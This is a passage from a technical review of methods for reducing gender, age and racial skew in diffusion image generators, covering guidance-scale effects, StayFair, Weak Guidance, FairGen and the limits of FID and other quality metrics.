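|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Labelled images for each attribute | A predictor per attribute | The operator |
| Debias Anything | A sentence per group | An adapter per generator | The operator |
| Score Guidance | A sentence or example images per group | Nothing | The operator |
| SelfDebias | Nothing | A small network and clusters per prompt | The clustering |

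A method that uses no labels can still be biased, because CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from captioned pictures and whatever they associate with "a woman" influences how the method steers images. For a service with varied prompts, the computation needed for each prompt matters more than whether the method needs labels. Generating two thousand images before the first corrected one is practical for a prompt that thousands of people use, but not for one that a user has just typed.

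### Optimising the whole sampling run

All four of these methods base each push on a partly finished image. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) instead sample the whole batch, examine the finished images, and then change the sampling process that produced them.

They treat sampling as a moving object that a controller can nudge. If f(x, t) is the sampler's own movement at time t, the corrected movement is

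dx/dt = f(x, t) + u(t)

where u(t) is a small added perturbation, different for each image and each step. The system looks for the perturbations that minimise

KL( p̂ ‖ target ) + (ρ/2) · ∫ ‖u(t)‖² dt

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the group shares of the finished batch are from the target. The second term penalises large perturbations, so the images stay close to what the generator would otherwise have produced. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two terms.

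The search starts with no perturbation. The system generates the batch, and an image classifier estimates the group shares. A backward pass through all the steps then computes how a small change at each step would have changed the result. The system uses this to update every perturbation, then generates the batch again from the same starting noise. Luan and colleagues usually repeat this ten times.

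The tests used a face generator trained on FFHQ, with batches of 20 to 24 images and 960 images per test. The targets in the table are equal shares for each group. The comparison method used ordinary guidance with the same measure of imbalance, computed at each step from the estimated finished images.

| Attribute | FD, uncorrected | FD, guidance | FD, optimised | FID, uncorrected | FID, guidance | FID, optimised |
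|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (3 groups) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 50.7 | 114.8 | 48.6 |
| Gender | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.0087 | 50.7 | 78.0 | 48.4 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.038 | 50.7 | 104.4 | 45.6 |

The method also handled unequal targets. With a target of 70% women and 30% men, the FD fell from 0.33 to 0.001. Luan and colleagues also aimed for equal shares of all 24 combinations of age, gender and race at once, using batches of 72 images. The share of people who would have had to belong to a different combination to meet that target fell from 57% to 11%. A version for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that FLUX also uses, did slightly better on this test.

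These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier steered the images and measured the result. An optimiser that can adjust an image ten times may find changes that affect this classifier's judgement more than a person's. The penalty on large perturbations doesn't rule this out, since small changes can often fool a classifier. The published faces do show real changes to wrinkles and face shape, but an independent classifier or human raters would be a much better test.

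The optimisation needs a lot of compute. A backward pass through the network takes two to three times as long as a forward pass, so each round takes three to four times as long as ordinary sampling. Ten rounds take 30 to 40 times as long, plus a final run. In the same time, a filter with an accurate classifier could reach an equal gender split whenever the rarer gender makes up at least 1.7% of the output. The FFHQ generator's uncorrected split was about 54 to 46, so a filter would need to generate only about 1.1 images for each one it kept. Optimisation makes more sense for the 24 combinations, some of which may be so rare that filtering would take too long.

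Memory use depends mainly on the batch size. It rose from 1.2 GB for 8 images to 29.5 GB for 256 with a small model that generates tiny images. Luan and colleagues tested only generators that take no prompt, so the results for text-to-image models are unknown.

### When users ask for one image

Batch steering suits people generating large datasets. Most users of image generators ask for only one to four pictures, and a quota of half women cannot be applied to a single picture.

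A provider could fill a batch with requests from different users, but only if they all typed nearly the same prompt. If a batch holds three requests for an engineer and three for a nurse, and the engineers are turning out male and the nurses female, the batch already contains three men and three women. The system would therefore change nothing and leave both stereotypes intact. Generating 50 pictures for each one delivered would avoid this problem, but it takes as much computation as a filter that discards 49 of every 50 pictures.

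The alternative is to treat images generated over time as the batch. The 2025 version of *FairGen*, which uses adaptive latent guidance, keeps a memory of what it has generated. It computes a sentence embedding for each new prompt and uses it to look for a cluster of similar earlier prompts. If it finds one, it checks the group shares of that cluster's past images and steers the next image towards the group that is below its target share. If it finds none, it starts a new cluster. The memory holds a fixed number of clusters, and when it is full the system regroups them to make room.

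The steering itself resembles Fair Diffusion, except that a language model first rewrites the user's whole prompt for each group. For "A computer programmer works hard in office", one rewrite might begin "A female computer programmer" and the other "A male computer programmer". With c for the original prompt and c₁ and c₂ for the rewrites, the system uses the noise estimate

ε̃ = β · ε(x, c) + (1 − β) · I · [ ε(x, c₁) − ε(x, c₂) ]

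where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original estimate remains, and I is +1 or −1 depending on which group the memory calls for. The system does this only in the middle quarter of the run. Steering in the first quarter had much less effect, because later steps partly undid it, and steering in the last quarter made the images fit the prompt less well.

Keeping a running count of each group has two advantages over drawing each group at random. First, it removes most of the chance variation. Ten independent fair draws miss an even split by 12 percentage points on average, while a system that always steers towards the group with fewer images so far ends with five of each if every attempt succeeds. Second, it compensates for failed attempts, without anyone having to measure the failure rate in advance. If steering towards "man" always works but steering towards "woman" works only 80%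 of the time, random draws deliver 40% women, as with added words. A system with a running count would steer towards "woman" more often, until it did so 62.5% of the time and delivered 50% women. The classifier's errors still affect the count.

*FairGen* reports results on its own set of 2,000 prompts, half of them for testing, which describe people in short scenes instead of naming only a job. On Stable Diffusion 2, it lowered the gender bias score from 0.734 to 0.231, compared with 0.714 for Fair Diffusion and 0.508 for adding words to the prompt. The images matched the prompts about as well as before, and the full test took 14.9 hours instead of 12.3. The paper defines the score as the gap between the measured and target share, which cannot exceed 0.5 when the target is one half. Some reported scores are higher than that, so they are useful only for ranking the methods. No experiment replaces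 the memory with a random draw, so the gain may come mostly from the rewritten prompts.

A running count balances the provider's output as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that each user sees a balanced set of pictures. If two users take turns asking for an engineer, strict alternation would give one of them only women and the other only men, while the overall count stayed balanced. Tossing a coin to choose the gender whenever the count is level breaks this pattern, but each user's pictures are then effectively independent draws, so one in eight users with four pictures would still see a single gender. A user who generates four pictures in a row, with no other requests in between, would always see both.

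Keeping a separate count for each user solves this. Each user's first picture is a random draw, which is the most anyone can offer a person who asks for only one. Later pictures compensate for the first, so people who ask for several get a balanced set. But the provider has to store a history of each person's requests. *FairGen* already lists its stored prompt embeddings as a privacy concern, and a history tied to a user is more sensitive.

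The results also depend on which prompts the system counts together. If it treats almost every wording as a new prompt, most pictures will be the first in their cluster, and the memory will hold no earlier pictures to balance them against. If it puts "doctor" and "nurse" in one cluster, and steering nurses towards "man" often fails, the cluster will have too many women. The system will then steer more pictures of both jobs towards "man", and the doctors will end up mostly male.

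Correcting for old imbalances can also skew new pictures. Suppose an operator starts the count from a log of 1,000 pictures of engineers, 8% of them women. The system would have to draw 840 women in a row to reach equal numbers, so everyone who asked for an engineer in that period would get a woman. Starting from zero, or counting only recent pictures, avoids this.

Using a memory also loses the main benefit of a batch. The system chooses the group before it can tell which group the starting noise leans towards, so for some users it will have to steer the face far from what the noise would have produced. To avoid that, it can draw several starting noises and use one that already leans towards the chosen group.

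## Changing the starting noise, the conditioning and the guidance strength

A system can also reduce a skew by changing the guidance strength, the starting noise, or how accurately the network receives the prompt. Every sampling run already has these settings, and they affect each group's share of the generated images even when nobody adjusts them for that purpose.

### Why stronger guidance can enlarge a majority

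In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each image x by f(x) to the power w. Here f(x) is how many times likelier the image is with the prompt than with the null prompt, and w is the guidance scale minus 1. Adding up the images that show group a gives that group's share:

p_w(a) ∝ p(a) · E[ f^w | a ]

where p(a) is the share without guidance, and the last factor is the average of f^w over the group's images.

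Suppose 70% of the pictures show men, and f is 1.2 for every man and 1 for every woman. At w = 5, each man counts 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as much as each woman, and the share of men rises to about 85%. At w = 7.5 it reaches 90%.

If f is constant within each group, the factor is 1.2 when the generator draws 70% men with the prompt and 66% with the null prompt. Raising the guidance scale keeps magnifying this small difference of 4 points.

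Under this formula, guidance raises the share of the group that the prompt makes more common than the null prompt does, even if that group is the smaller one. If women made up 30% of the pictures but had the higher f, guidance at w = 5 would raise their share to 52%.

### Measurements at different scales

For *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1,000 pictures each of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers at five guidance scales. As the scale rose, the more common gender's share grew and the pictures matched the prompt more closely. Lowering the scale therefore reduces the skew without extra computation, but it makes the generator follow the prompt less closely.

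*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on deliberately skewed data, such as portraits in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The models could show a weaker skew than their training data at low guidance scales, but they exaggerated the skew at high scales.

The number of sampling steps also affects the skew. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for lawyers and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. They suspect that numerical errors in short runs push some images away from the majority. Image quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so very long runs may increase the skew without improving the images. Even at the lowest share of men, only about 5% of the lawyers were women, so changing the number of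 steps is not enough to correct the skew.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined where along the guidance scale the change happens, using coloured digits in which each digit stood for an occupation and its colour for gender. Without guidance, the colour shares were about 2 percentage points from those in the training data. They moved much further away as the scale rose, and about two thirds of that movement came between the two lowest scales tested. If text-to-image models behave similarly, lowering the scale from 7.5 to 5 will not help much. An operator would have to go close to 1, where image quality suffers.

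### Model bias and guidance bias

The 2026 paper introduces StayFair, a correction that aims to keep group shares constant when the user changes the guidance scale. (Eunji Kim worked on both this paper and the one from 2024.) It splits the total bias into two parts. With Q_s(a) for a group's share at scale s, T(a) for its target share and s₀ for a reference scale,

Q_s(a) − T(a) = [ Q_s(a) − Q_s₀(a) ] + [ Q_s₀(a) − T(a) ]

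The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a generator produces 40% at the reference scale but 25% at the user's scale. The guidance bias is then −15 percentage points and the model bias is −10. StayFair is meant to remove only the guidance bias.

The shares stay constant only if E[f^w | a] is the same for every group at every w. Equal averages of f are not enough. Suppose two groups start with equal shares. In the first, f is always 1, while in the second it is 0.5 for half the images and 1.5 for the rest. Both groups average 1, so their shares are still equal at w = 1. At w = 5, the second group's average of f^w is 3.8, and its share rises to 79%.

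Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues therefore require f to have the same distribution in every group, a condition called strong demographic parity. They prove in their first theorem that the shares then stay the same at every scale. If f has the same distribution in two groups, so does f^w, and its averages in those groups must match.

### What the theorem leaves open about real sampling

The theorem describes an ideal target distribution in which every image is reweighted by exactly f^w, but a guided sampler does not generally produce that distribution. To do so, it would have to compute f^w for every finished image that a noisy image could become, then average the results. Guidance in effect averages f first and then raises the average to the power w. If f is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and w is 5, the correct value is about 3.8, but guidance uses 1.

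A second theorem extends the result to actual sampling in a special case. It assumes that the images follow a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of f is linear in the finished image, and the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The two ways of averaging then differ only by a factor that is the same for every noisy image, so the sampler pushes in the right direction. Real images and neural networks don't meet these assumptions, so evidence that shares stay constant for them has to come from measurement.

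One set of measurements used classifier guidance, in which a separately trained classifier supplies f. When training this classifier, StayFair adds a penalty that matches women and men at similar noise levels and reduces the differences between their scores. On small CelebA faces, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across guidance scales fell from 20.6 to 3.5 points for smiling people, and from 39.2 to 12.4 points for people with blond hair.

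### Shifting the null prompt

Most text-to-image systems have no such classifier to retrain. Their f comes from the difference between the estimates with the prompt and with the null prompt, so StayFair changes the null prompt's embedding:

E(∅_c) = E(∅) + α(c) · v

where v is the embedding of "male" minus that of "female", scaled to length 1, and α(c) is a strength chosen for the prompt c. Because guidance subtracts the null-prompt estimate, moving the null prompt towards "male" pushes the pictures towards women. In the example of 70% and 66% men, the right shift would make the null prompt draw 70% men as well, and f would no longer favour either gender.

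A single shift only approximates the theorem's condition, because it can't make the whole distribution of f equal in both groups. It also aims to keep the groups' shares constant rather than make them equal. At a guidance scale of 1 the null-prompt terms cancel and the shift has no effect, so if a model draws 10% women without guidance, the aim is to keep that share at 10%.

The search version of StayFair finds the correction strength α by generating images at low and high guidance scales and adjusting α until the demographic shares roughly agree. A faster version generates five images at each end of the range, counts the women, and looks up an α that worked for prompts with similar counts. On Stable Diffusion 3, the share of women varied across scales by 9.9 points without correction, 8.6 points with the fast version and 7.8 points with the full search. Five images give a very noisy measurement,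 and a wrong α can make the skew worse.

### Results on three generators

Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues tested 33 occupations at five guidance scales per generator, with 100 images for each of three sets of seeds. The table shows how far the share of women was from 50% at each occupation's worst scale, averaged over occupations.

| Generator | Guidance scales | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
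| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | 1 to 5 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

On FLUX.2, the variation across guidance scales fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the fit to the prompt barely changed. The remaining skew is severe, at 36 points from parity, or a split of 86 to 14. The gain was smallest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because its tests started at a scale of 2.5 and missed the low scales where most of the guidance bias arises.

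The evaluation also dropped every image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender was below 70%. If the shift produced more androgynous faces, these figures would not show it.

Guidance can shrink a majority instead of enlarging it. On FLUX.2, it increased the majority gender's share for 96% of the prompts about jobs that are mostly male in the US, but for only 40% of the prompts about mostly female jobs. Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues trace this to a null prompt that leans female. They found that guidance tended to lower the share of women when that share started below about 63%, and to raise it when it started above. A prompt that produced 55% women would therefore usually produce a smaller share as the guidance scale rose, even though women were the majority. Shifting the null prompt towards "male" moved the threshold to 50%.

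The female lean might come from an attempt to rebalance the training data, though the data are not public. If so, the rebalancing made the generator's unprompted pictures more balanced or more female, but it also made its guided pictures of workers more male.

With four racial groups, the pattern is less regular. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance increased the majority group's share for authors but a minority group's share for singers and scientists. StayFair reduced the variation across guidance scales only from 20.2 to 16.0 points. It uses one direction per occupation, from the group whose share guidance reduces most to the group whose share it increases most. One direction cannot represent every change among four groups.

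### Models that were already corrected

A correction tuned at one guidance scale can lose much of its effect at another. Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues tested this on two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one fine-tuned by Shen and colleagues and the other modified with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights. Both corrections were tuned for a scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women varied by an average of 19.3 points in the fine-tuned model and 13.2 points in the UCE model.

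To apply StayFair, the system leaves the corrected model's estimate at its own scale unchanged and uses the shifted null prompt only for the difference:

ε̃ = ε_fair(x, c) + (s − s₀) · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅_c) ]

At s = s₀ the second term disappears, so the corrected model works exactly as before. The correction reduced the variation to 9.4 points for the fine-tuned model and 7.6 for UCE.

Retraining for several scales worked less well. Fine-tuning one model on randomly chosen scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points, but the average distance from parity grew from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Fine-tuning a separate model for each scale lowered the average distance slightly, but the variation was still 17.9 points because the models erred in different directions.

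An operator who lets users choose the guidance scale therefore needs to audit the generator at several scales, which multiplies the number of images needed. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to avoid generating them all by training a small network to predict how CLIP's score for "masculine" changes during sampling at a given scale. Each prediction took 0.26 seconds, compared with 5.0 seconds to generate an image. But the training used 4,800 actual sampling runs for each prompt, so the method saves time only in very large audits.

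They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair. The table shows the largest gap across the scales between the average masculine score and 0.5.

| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

Rahman and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.10. The gaps for lawyers and librarians exceeded this limit even with StayFair, and the result for scientists was inconclusive. The ranges cover sampling error but not the network's prediction errors. In separate tests at new scales, the network's predictions matched the real scores to within random variation in 18 of 24 cases.

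### Adding noise to the conditioning

Another way to weaken the prompt's influence is to blur it early in the run, when the main features of the picture form. *CADS* (2023) introduced a method that replaces the prompt embedding c with

ĉ = √γ · c + k · √(1 − γ) · n

where n is random noise and k its strength. The weight γ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. With the default settings, the network receives only noise in place of the prompt for the first 10% of the run. The prompt then fades in over the next 30%, and the last 60% uses the original embedding. The system also rescales ĉ to the mean and spread of c.

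*CADS* reports greater variety, measured by FID, recall and the similarity between images, with a smaller gain on Stable Diffusion than on the other models. These metrics don't measure the share of images that show each demographic group. Eunji Kim and colleagues later measured those shares on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that CADS reduced both gender and racial skew. Adding more noise, or adding it for longer, reduced the skew further but made the images match the prompt less closely.

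The effect was less reliable on other models. In pictures of teachers, CADS hardly changed the racial skew in Stable Diffusion 2 and increased the gender skew in SDXL. This can happen because the noise has no demographic target, unlike the noise that FairImagen adds along group directions. The noise weakens the prompt's effect, so the pictures become more like those the generator would draw without a prompt. If those unprompted pictures are more skewed than its usual pictures of teachers, the noise will increase the skew among teachers.

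### Why greater variety may leave the shares unchanged

Other methods try to make a set of images more varied without making the prompt less precise. Some push the images in a batch apart, either in pixel space or in a network's feature space. Others push each image towards parts of the feature space where the generator rarely places images. d'Audiffret and colleagues review both kinds and note that none controls the share of a demographic group, but their review gives no measured shares for these methods. Their own method uses a separate term, not its diversity term, to set the shares.

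A set of pictures can become more varied while its demographic skew stays the same. Suppose ten pictures of engineers show eight men and two women, all in an office, and variety is measured as the average number of traits, out of gender and setting, on which two pictures differ. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 differ in gender and none in setting, so the score is 0.36. If five of the engineers were outdoors instead, 25 pairs would differ in setting and the score would rise to 0.91, but there would still be eight men and two women.

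Balancing gender instead, with everyone still in the office, would raise the score only to 0.56. A method that maximises this kind of variety would therefore change the settings before balancing gender. Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions for pose, lighting, clothing and style, and gender accounts for only a small part of the difference between two pictures.

Pushing generation towards rare images has a related problem, because the rare images may be unusual scenes rather than pictures of women. For example, a picture of a male engineer hanging upside down from a bridge is rarer than an ordinary portrait of a female engineer. Even if the push does favour women, it has no mechanism for stopping at the target share.

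More randomness during sampling does not necessarily help either. Roos and colleagues tested images of digits in which each digit usually had a particular background colour, and found that adding fresh noise during the run made the usual colours even more common. They suggest that noise can move an image from one path to another and that most paths lead to the majority colour. The noise mattered only in the middle of the run, when the colour was being decided.

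### Choosing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, a system can filter the starting noises instead of the finished images and get the same result. This can take less compute, because a short preview may be enough to identify the demographic group.

In the earlier example with 8% women, a filter that picks each picture's gender at random needs 6.8 full runs per finished picture. If a preview takes 5 steps and a full run takes 30, the previews take about as much computation as 1.1 full runs. Adding the full run that produces the finished picture brings the total to 2.1 runs instead of 6.8. The saving depends on the preview showing the same gender as the full run.

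Another option, which d'Audiffret and colleagues mention among the methods for greater variety, is to boost the starting noise, making its values larger than usual. For a 64×64×4 latent, the length of a random noise array is nearly always within 2% of 128, so even a 3% boost produces noise that ordinary sampling would almost never give the generator. The boost itself does not favour any gender or race.

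Eunji Kim and colleagues looked for evidence that unusual noises lead to pictures of minority groups. They generated pictures with prompts that named the less common gender in an occupation, asking for female doctors, for example. They then added noise to these pictures and denoised them again with a neutral prompt. For all four occupations they tried, the less common gender appeared more often than it did from ordinary noise.

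They conclude that Stable Diffusion has an "inherent fairness" that ordinary sampling misses. But the test allows a simpler explanation. A noised picture can retain traces of the original, such as the outline of the hair, and the network may simply be restoring the woman in the original picture. Even if the conclusion is right, the test gives no way to find such noises without first generating a picture of the desired group.

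### Weak Guidance

Eunji Kim and colleagues built a correction on this test, and StayFair's developers call it Weak Guidance. It starts each run from ordinary noise rather than selected noise and gives it a small push towards a randomly chosen group, so that noises that would have led to the majority lead to a minority instead.

Weak Guidance computes a group direction by subtracting the embedding of an empty text from the embedding of a word such as "female". Embedding arithmetic uses a similar direction, but Weak Guidance adds its direction only to the token that marks the end of the prompt and to the padding after it, so the vectors for the user's own words stay the same. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Weak Guidance uses only the altered embedding for the first 10% of the steps, then alternates between the original and the altered one.

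This placement is meant to let an explicit request override the added direction. Adding the direction for "female" at every position made prompts for men produce mostly women. With the restricted placement, "a photo of a male nurse" still produced a man 90% of the time, compared with 40% for Fair Diffusion.

The table shows the share of the less common gender among 1,000 images per occupation from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

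| Occupation | Less common gender | No correction | Fair Diffusion | Weak Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Women | 3% | 45% | 39% |
| Doctor | Women | 8% | 50% | 33% |
| Pilot | Women | 15% | 74% | 41% |
| Technician | Women | 1% | 55% | 16% |
| Fashion designer | Men | 8% | 33% | 45% |
| Librarian | Men | 19% | 30% | 42% |
| Teacher | Men | 22% | 21% | 49% |
| Nurse | Men | 1% | 16% | 4% |

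Both corrections reduced the average distance from parity from 40 points to about 17. Weak Guidance was less effective on Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced the average only from 48 to 35 points and nurses remained almost entirely female.

All these images came from the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the occupation. Eunji Kim and colleagues also tried five other wordings, such as "a painting of a" and "in the workplace", with 35 occupations. Weak Guidance had almost no effect on these prompts. Averaging the published figures gives a mean distance from parity of 32.3 points without correction, 31.7 with Weak Guidance and 13.3 with Fair Diffusion. With Weak Guidance, the share of women rose from 3% to 6% among CEOs and stayed at 2% among farmers. It isn't clear why the wording matters so much, but an operator can't assume that the results in the table apply to the prompts users type.

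The figures for race are hard to interpret because CLIP's labels may be unreliable. It labelled only 9% of the uncorrected CEOs as white and half of them as Latino. After correction, it labelled even fewer CEOs as white, 2.5%, although the system chose each of the five groups equally often. By CLIP's labels, the largest group's share fell for every occupation, for example from 89% to 52% for librarians.

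Weak Guidance also depends on the guidance scale. Its group direction is part of the prompt embedding, so guidance amplifies it, and Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues found that the correction is too weak at low scales. Fair Diffusion fails at high scales because its separate push stays the same size while the push from the prompt grows. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, moving the null prompt away from the group chosen for each image reduced the average distance from parity across five scales from 6.6 to 2.9 points for Weak Guidance and from 5.4 to 3.8 for Fair Diffusion.

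## Damage to images, side effects and what stays uncorrected

Published scores for different corrections are rarely comparable, because each paper uses its own prompts, classifier and reference photos. The closest thing to a common test is a comparison compiled by d'Audiffret and colleagues, which covers seven corrections for gender, age and race on the same prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Seven corrections on one test

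The prompts are "A face of a" followed by doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist, with 500 images for each occupation. FD is the average over the four occupations, with equal shares as the target. FID compares all 2,000 images with FFHQ, a collection of real portrait photos.

| Method | Gender FD | FID | Age FD | FID | Race FD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.564 | 120.1 | 0.752 | 120.1 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
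| Latent editing (fixed shift in h-space) | 0.408 | 166.1 | 0.682 | 200.9 | 0.524 | 153.1 |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 | 151.7 | 0.506 | 147.7 | 0.544 | 126.9 |
| Learned h-space directions | 0.305 | 129.4 | 0.052 | 113.8 | 0.175 | 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning (retrains the model) | 0.050 | 161.5 | 0.746 | 161.5 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 112.8 | 0.049 | 99.2 | 0.401 | 119.9 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 122.1 | 0.133 | 114.9 | 0.266 | 116.9 |
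| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 113.8 | 0.206 | 110.6 | 0.195 | 114.7 |

ICM, a method from 2026, uses labelled examples to find where in the network an attribute is determined. d'Audiffret and colleagues copied its row from the ICM paper and the other rows, except their own method's, from the DiffLens paper. When they reran the uncorrected model, they got almost the same FDs but an FID of 117.1 instead of 120.1. A difference of a few points in FID, such as DiffLens's one-point lead over Debias Anything for gender, therefore means little.

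DiffLens removed 92% of the gender discrepancy but only 28% of the racial one. Debias Anything removed between 65% and 73% on each attribute, and d'Audiffret and colleagues stress that only their method gets the discrepancy below 0.21 on all three. That cut-off makes their method look better than the averages over the three attributes do, which are 0.16 for ICM, 0.17 for DiffLens, 0.18 for the learned directions and 0.20 for Debias Anything. However, Debias Anything needs only a sentence for each group, while DiffLens and ICM need labelled examples.

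Balancing Act does much worse here than in its own paper, where it brought doctors to an FD of 0.015 and slightly improved FID. Part of the difference in FD comes from nurses and receptionists, who are harder to correct. The different reference photos may explain why FID now gets worse. The fine-tuned model has the same FID in all three columns, which suggests that the DiffLens paper tested a single model. That model may not have been trained on this age target.

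### Why FID can improve when the pictures do not

FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2 (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature averages −5 in pictures of men and +5 in pictures of women, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The reference photos show equal numbers of men and women, but 90% of the generator's pictures show men. Its FID is 19.8, even if every picture is flawless. If a correction produces an equal split but distorts every picture, raising the feature by 3, FID falls to 9.0, although the distortion is three times the standard deviation within each group.

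This may be why latent editing, despite its visible artefacts, had the best gender FID when Parihar and colleagues compared CelebA-HQ faces with balanced reference photos. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with FFHQ as the reference, latent editing had some of the worst FIDs in the table.

Other distances between sets of images have the same weakness. d'Audiffret and colleagues tested SGMS, an existing method for making images more varied, by comparing its output with the rarest photos in CelebA. They measured the distance with MIND, an alternative to FID that does not assume Gaussian features. At one strong setting, MIND improved from 124 to 28, but precision, the share of the output that resembles the reference photos, fell from 0.97 to 0.77 and the images had visible artefacts. They therefore considered only settings with a precision of at least 0.95.

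A worse FID is more informative than a better one. If the group shares move towards those of the reference set and FID still rises, the images themselves have probably got worse. When d'Audiffret and colleagues steered a small face generator towards more eyeglasses, FID first fell from 16.2 to 11.6. With stronger steering it rose to 21.2, even though the share of people with glasses kept moving towards one half. The improving shares cannot explain that rise, and they could have hidden some damage during the initial fall.

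FID also depends on the number of images and the choice of reference photos. One setting of Debias Anything scored 6.6 with 5,000 images and 2.5 with 50,000. The reference photos in FFHQ are mostly ordinary portraits, so a correction that removed the firefighters' helmets could improve FID while making the images match the prompt less closely.

### Checks that separate quality from group shares

Comparing the generated images of each group with real photos of the same group removes the effect of the groups' shares. In the example with one feature, the men's FID would be 0 before the correction and 9 after it.

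It also helps to score altered pictures separately from unaltered ones. Suppose 8 of every 100 pictures of engineers show women, and the correction turns 42 of the men into women. Then 84% of the pictures of women have been altered, and none of the pictures of men. If each alteration lowers a quality score by 10%, the overall average falls by only 4.2%, but the average for women, the group the correction was meant to help, falls by 8.4%, and the average for men doesn't change.

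Comparing images generated from the same seed with and without the correction shows what else it changed. d'Audiffret and colleagues report the CLIP similarity between the two versions, which is 1 if the correction does nothing, so the comparison is fair only between methods that reach similar group shares. DiffLens scores 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender, but race is also the attribute it corrects least. A cleaner test uses only the images whose group did not need to change, where any difference is a side effect. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also compare the area outside the people, which isolates changes to the background.

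Scores for fit to the prompt can miss severe damage. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 test, latent editing for age raised FID to 200.9, but the CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell only from 0.616 to 0.612. An automatic rating of how attractive pictures look can even rise while their fit to the prompt worsens, as happened when Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön applied embedding arithmetic to group pictures in FLUX.1-dev and the rating rose by 0.34. Models that rate images may also give higher scores to some demographic groups, so their scores can change just because the groups' shares changed.

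Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3 and measured image quality without reference photos. The table shows their gender results for 100 occupations. The group score is the normalized version, where 1 means equal shares.

| Method | Group score | Fit to the prompt (CLIP) | Quality (MUSIQ) | Added seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.113 | 0.707 | 0.749 | |
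| Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.484 | 6.0 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.17 |
| FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 3.2 |
| FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues developed FairFlow, and their results for rival methods may depend on how they set those methods up. FairImagen scored 0.560 in its own paper on a version of the same generator, three times its score in Chen and colleagues' paper. The uncorrected model's MUSIQ score also differs, at 0.574 in the FairImagen paper and 0.749 in Chen and colleagues', so only differences within one paper are meaningful.

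Chen and colleagues also combine balance and quality into a single trade-off score. Fair Diffusion scores 0.69 and Weak Guidance scores 0.46, even though Fair Diffusion lost 35% of its MUSIQ score and Weak Guidance lost almost none. An operator who cares about image quality should look at the two measures separately.

Stronger correction doesn't always improve balance. When Chen and colleagues increased FairFlow's strength while correcting gender and race together, the group score fell from 0.494 to 0.336, and MUSIQ, a measure of image quality, fell from 0.670 to 0.551.

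Testing a correction on unrelated prompts shows whether it damages images that don't need correcting. Chen and colleagues tested this with 200 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photos. On Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow kept 99.8% of the original combined CLIP and MUSIQ score when it corrected gender, but 94.3% when it corrected gender and race together. A system that first checks whether a prompt will produce a person can avoid part of this loss.

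### Equal shares with unequal quality

Vérine and colleagues argue in their February 2026 paper that equal shares are not enough for fairness. Their criterion, equalized generative treatment, also requires the generator to imitate every group about equally well:

| D(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ) − D(P_b ‖ Q_b) | ≤ δ

Here Pₐ and Qₐ are the distributions of real and generated images of group a, D measures the distance between them, and δ is the largest acceptable gap between any two groups.

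If the generator matches the real shares, the overall distance is the average of the groups' distances, weighted by those shares. With two equal groups, an overall distance of 1 could mean that both groups are at 1, or that one is at 0.02 and the other at 1.98, as in a simple model that Vérine and colleagues construct. They also prove that for almost any overall distance, there is a model with the right shares in which one group's distance exceeds every other group's by nearly the overall distance.

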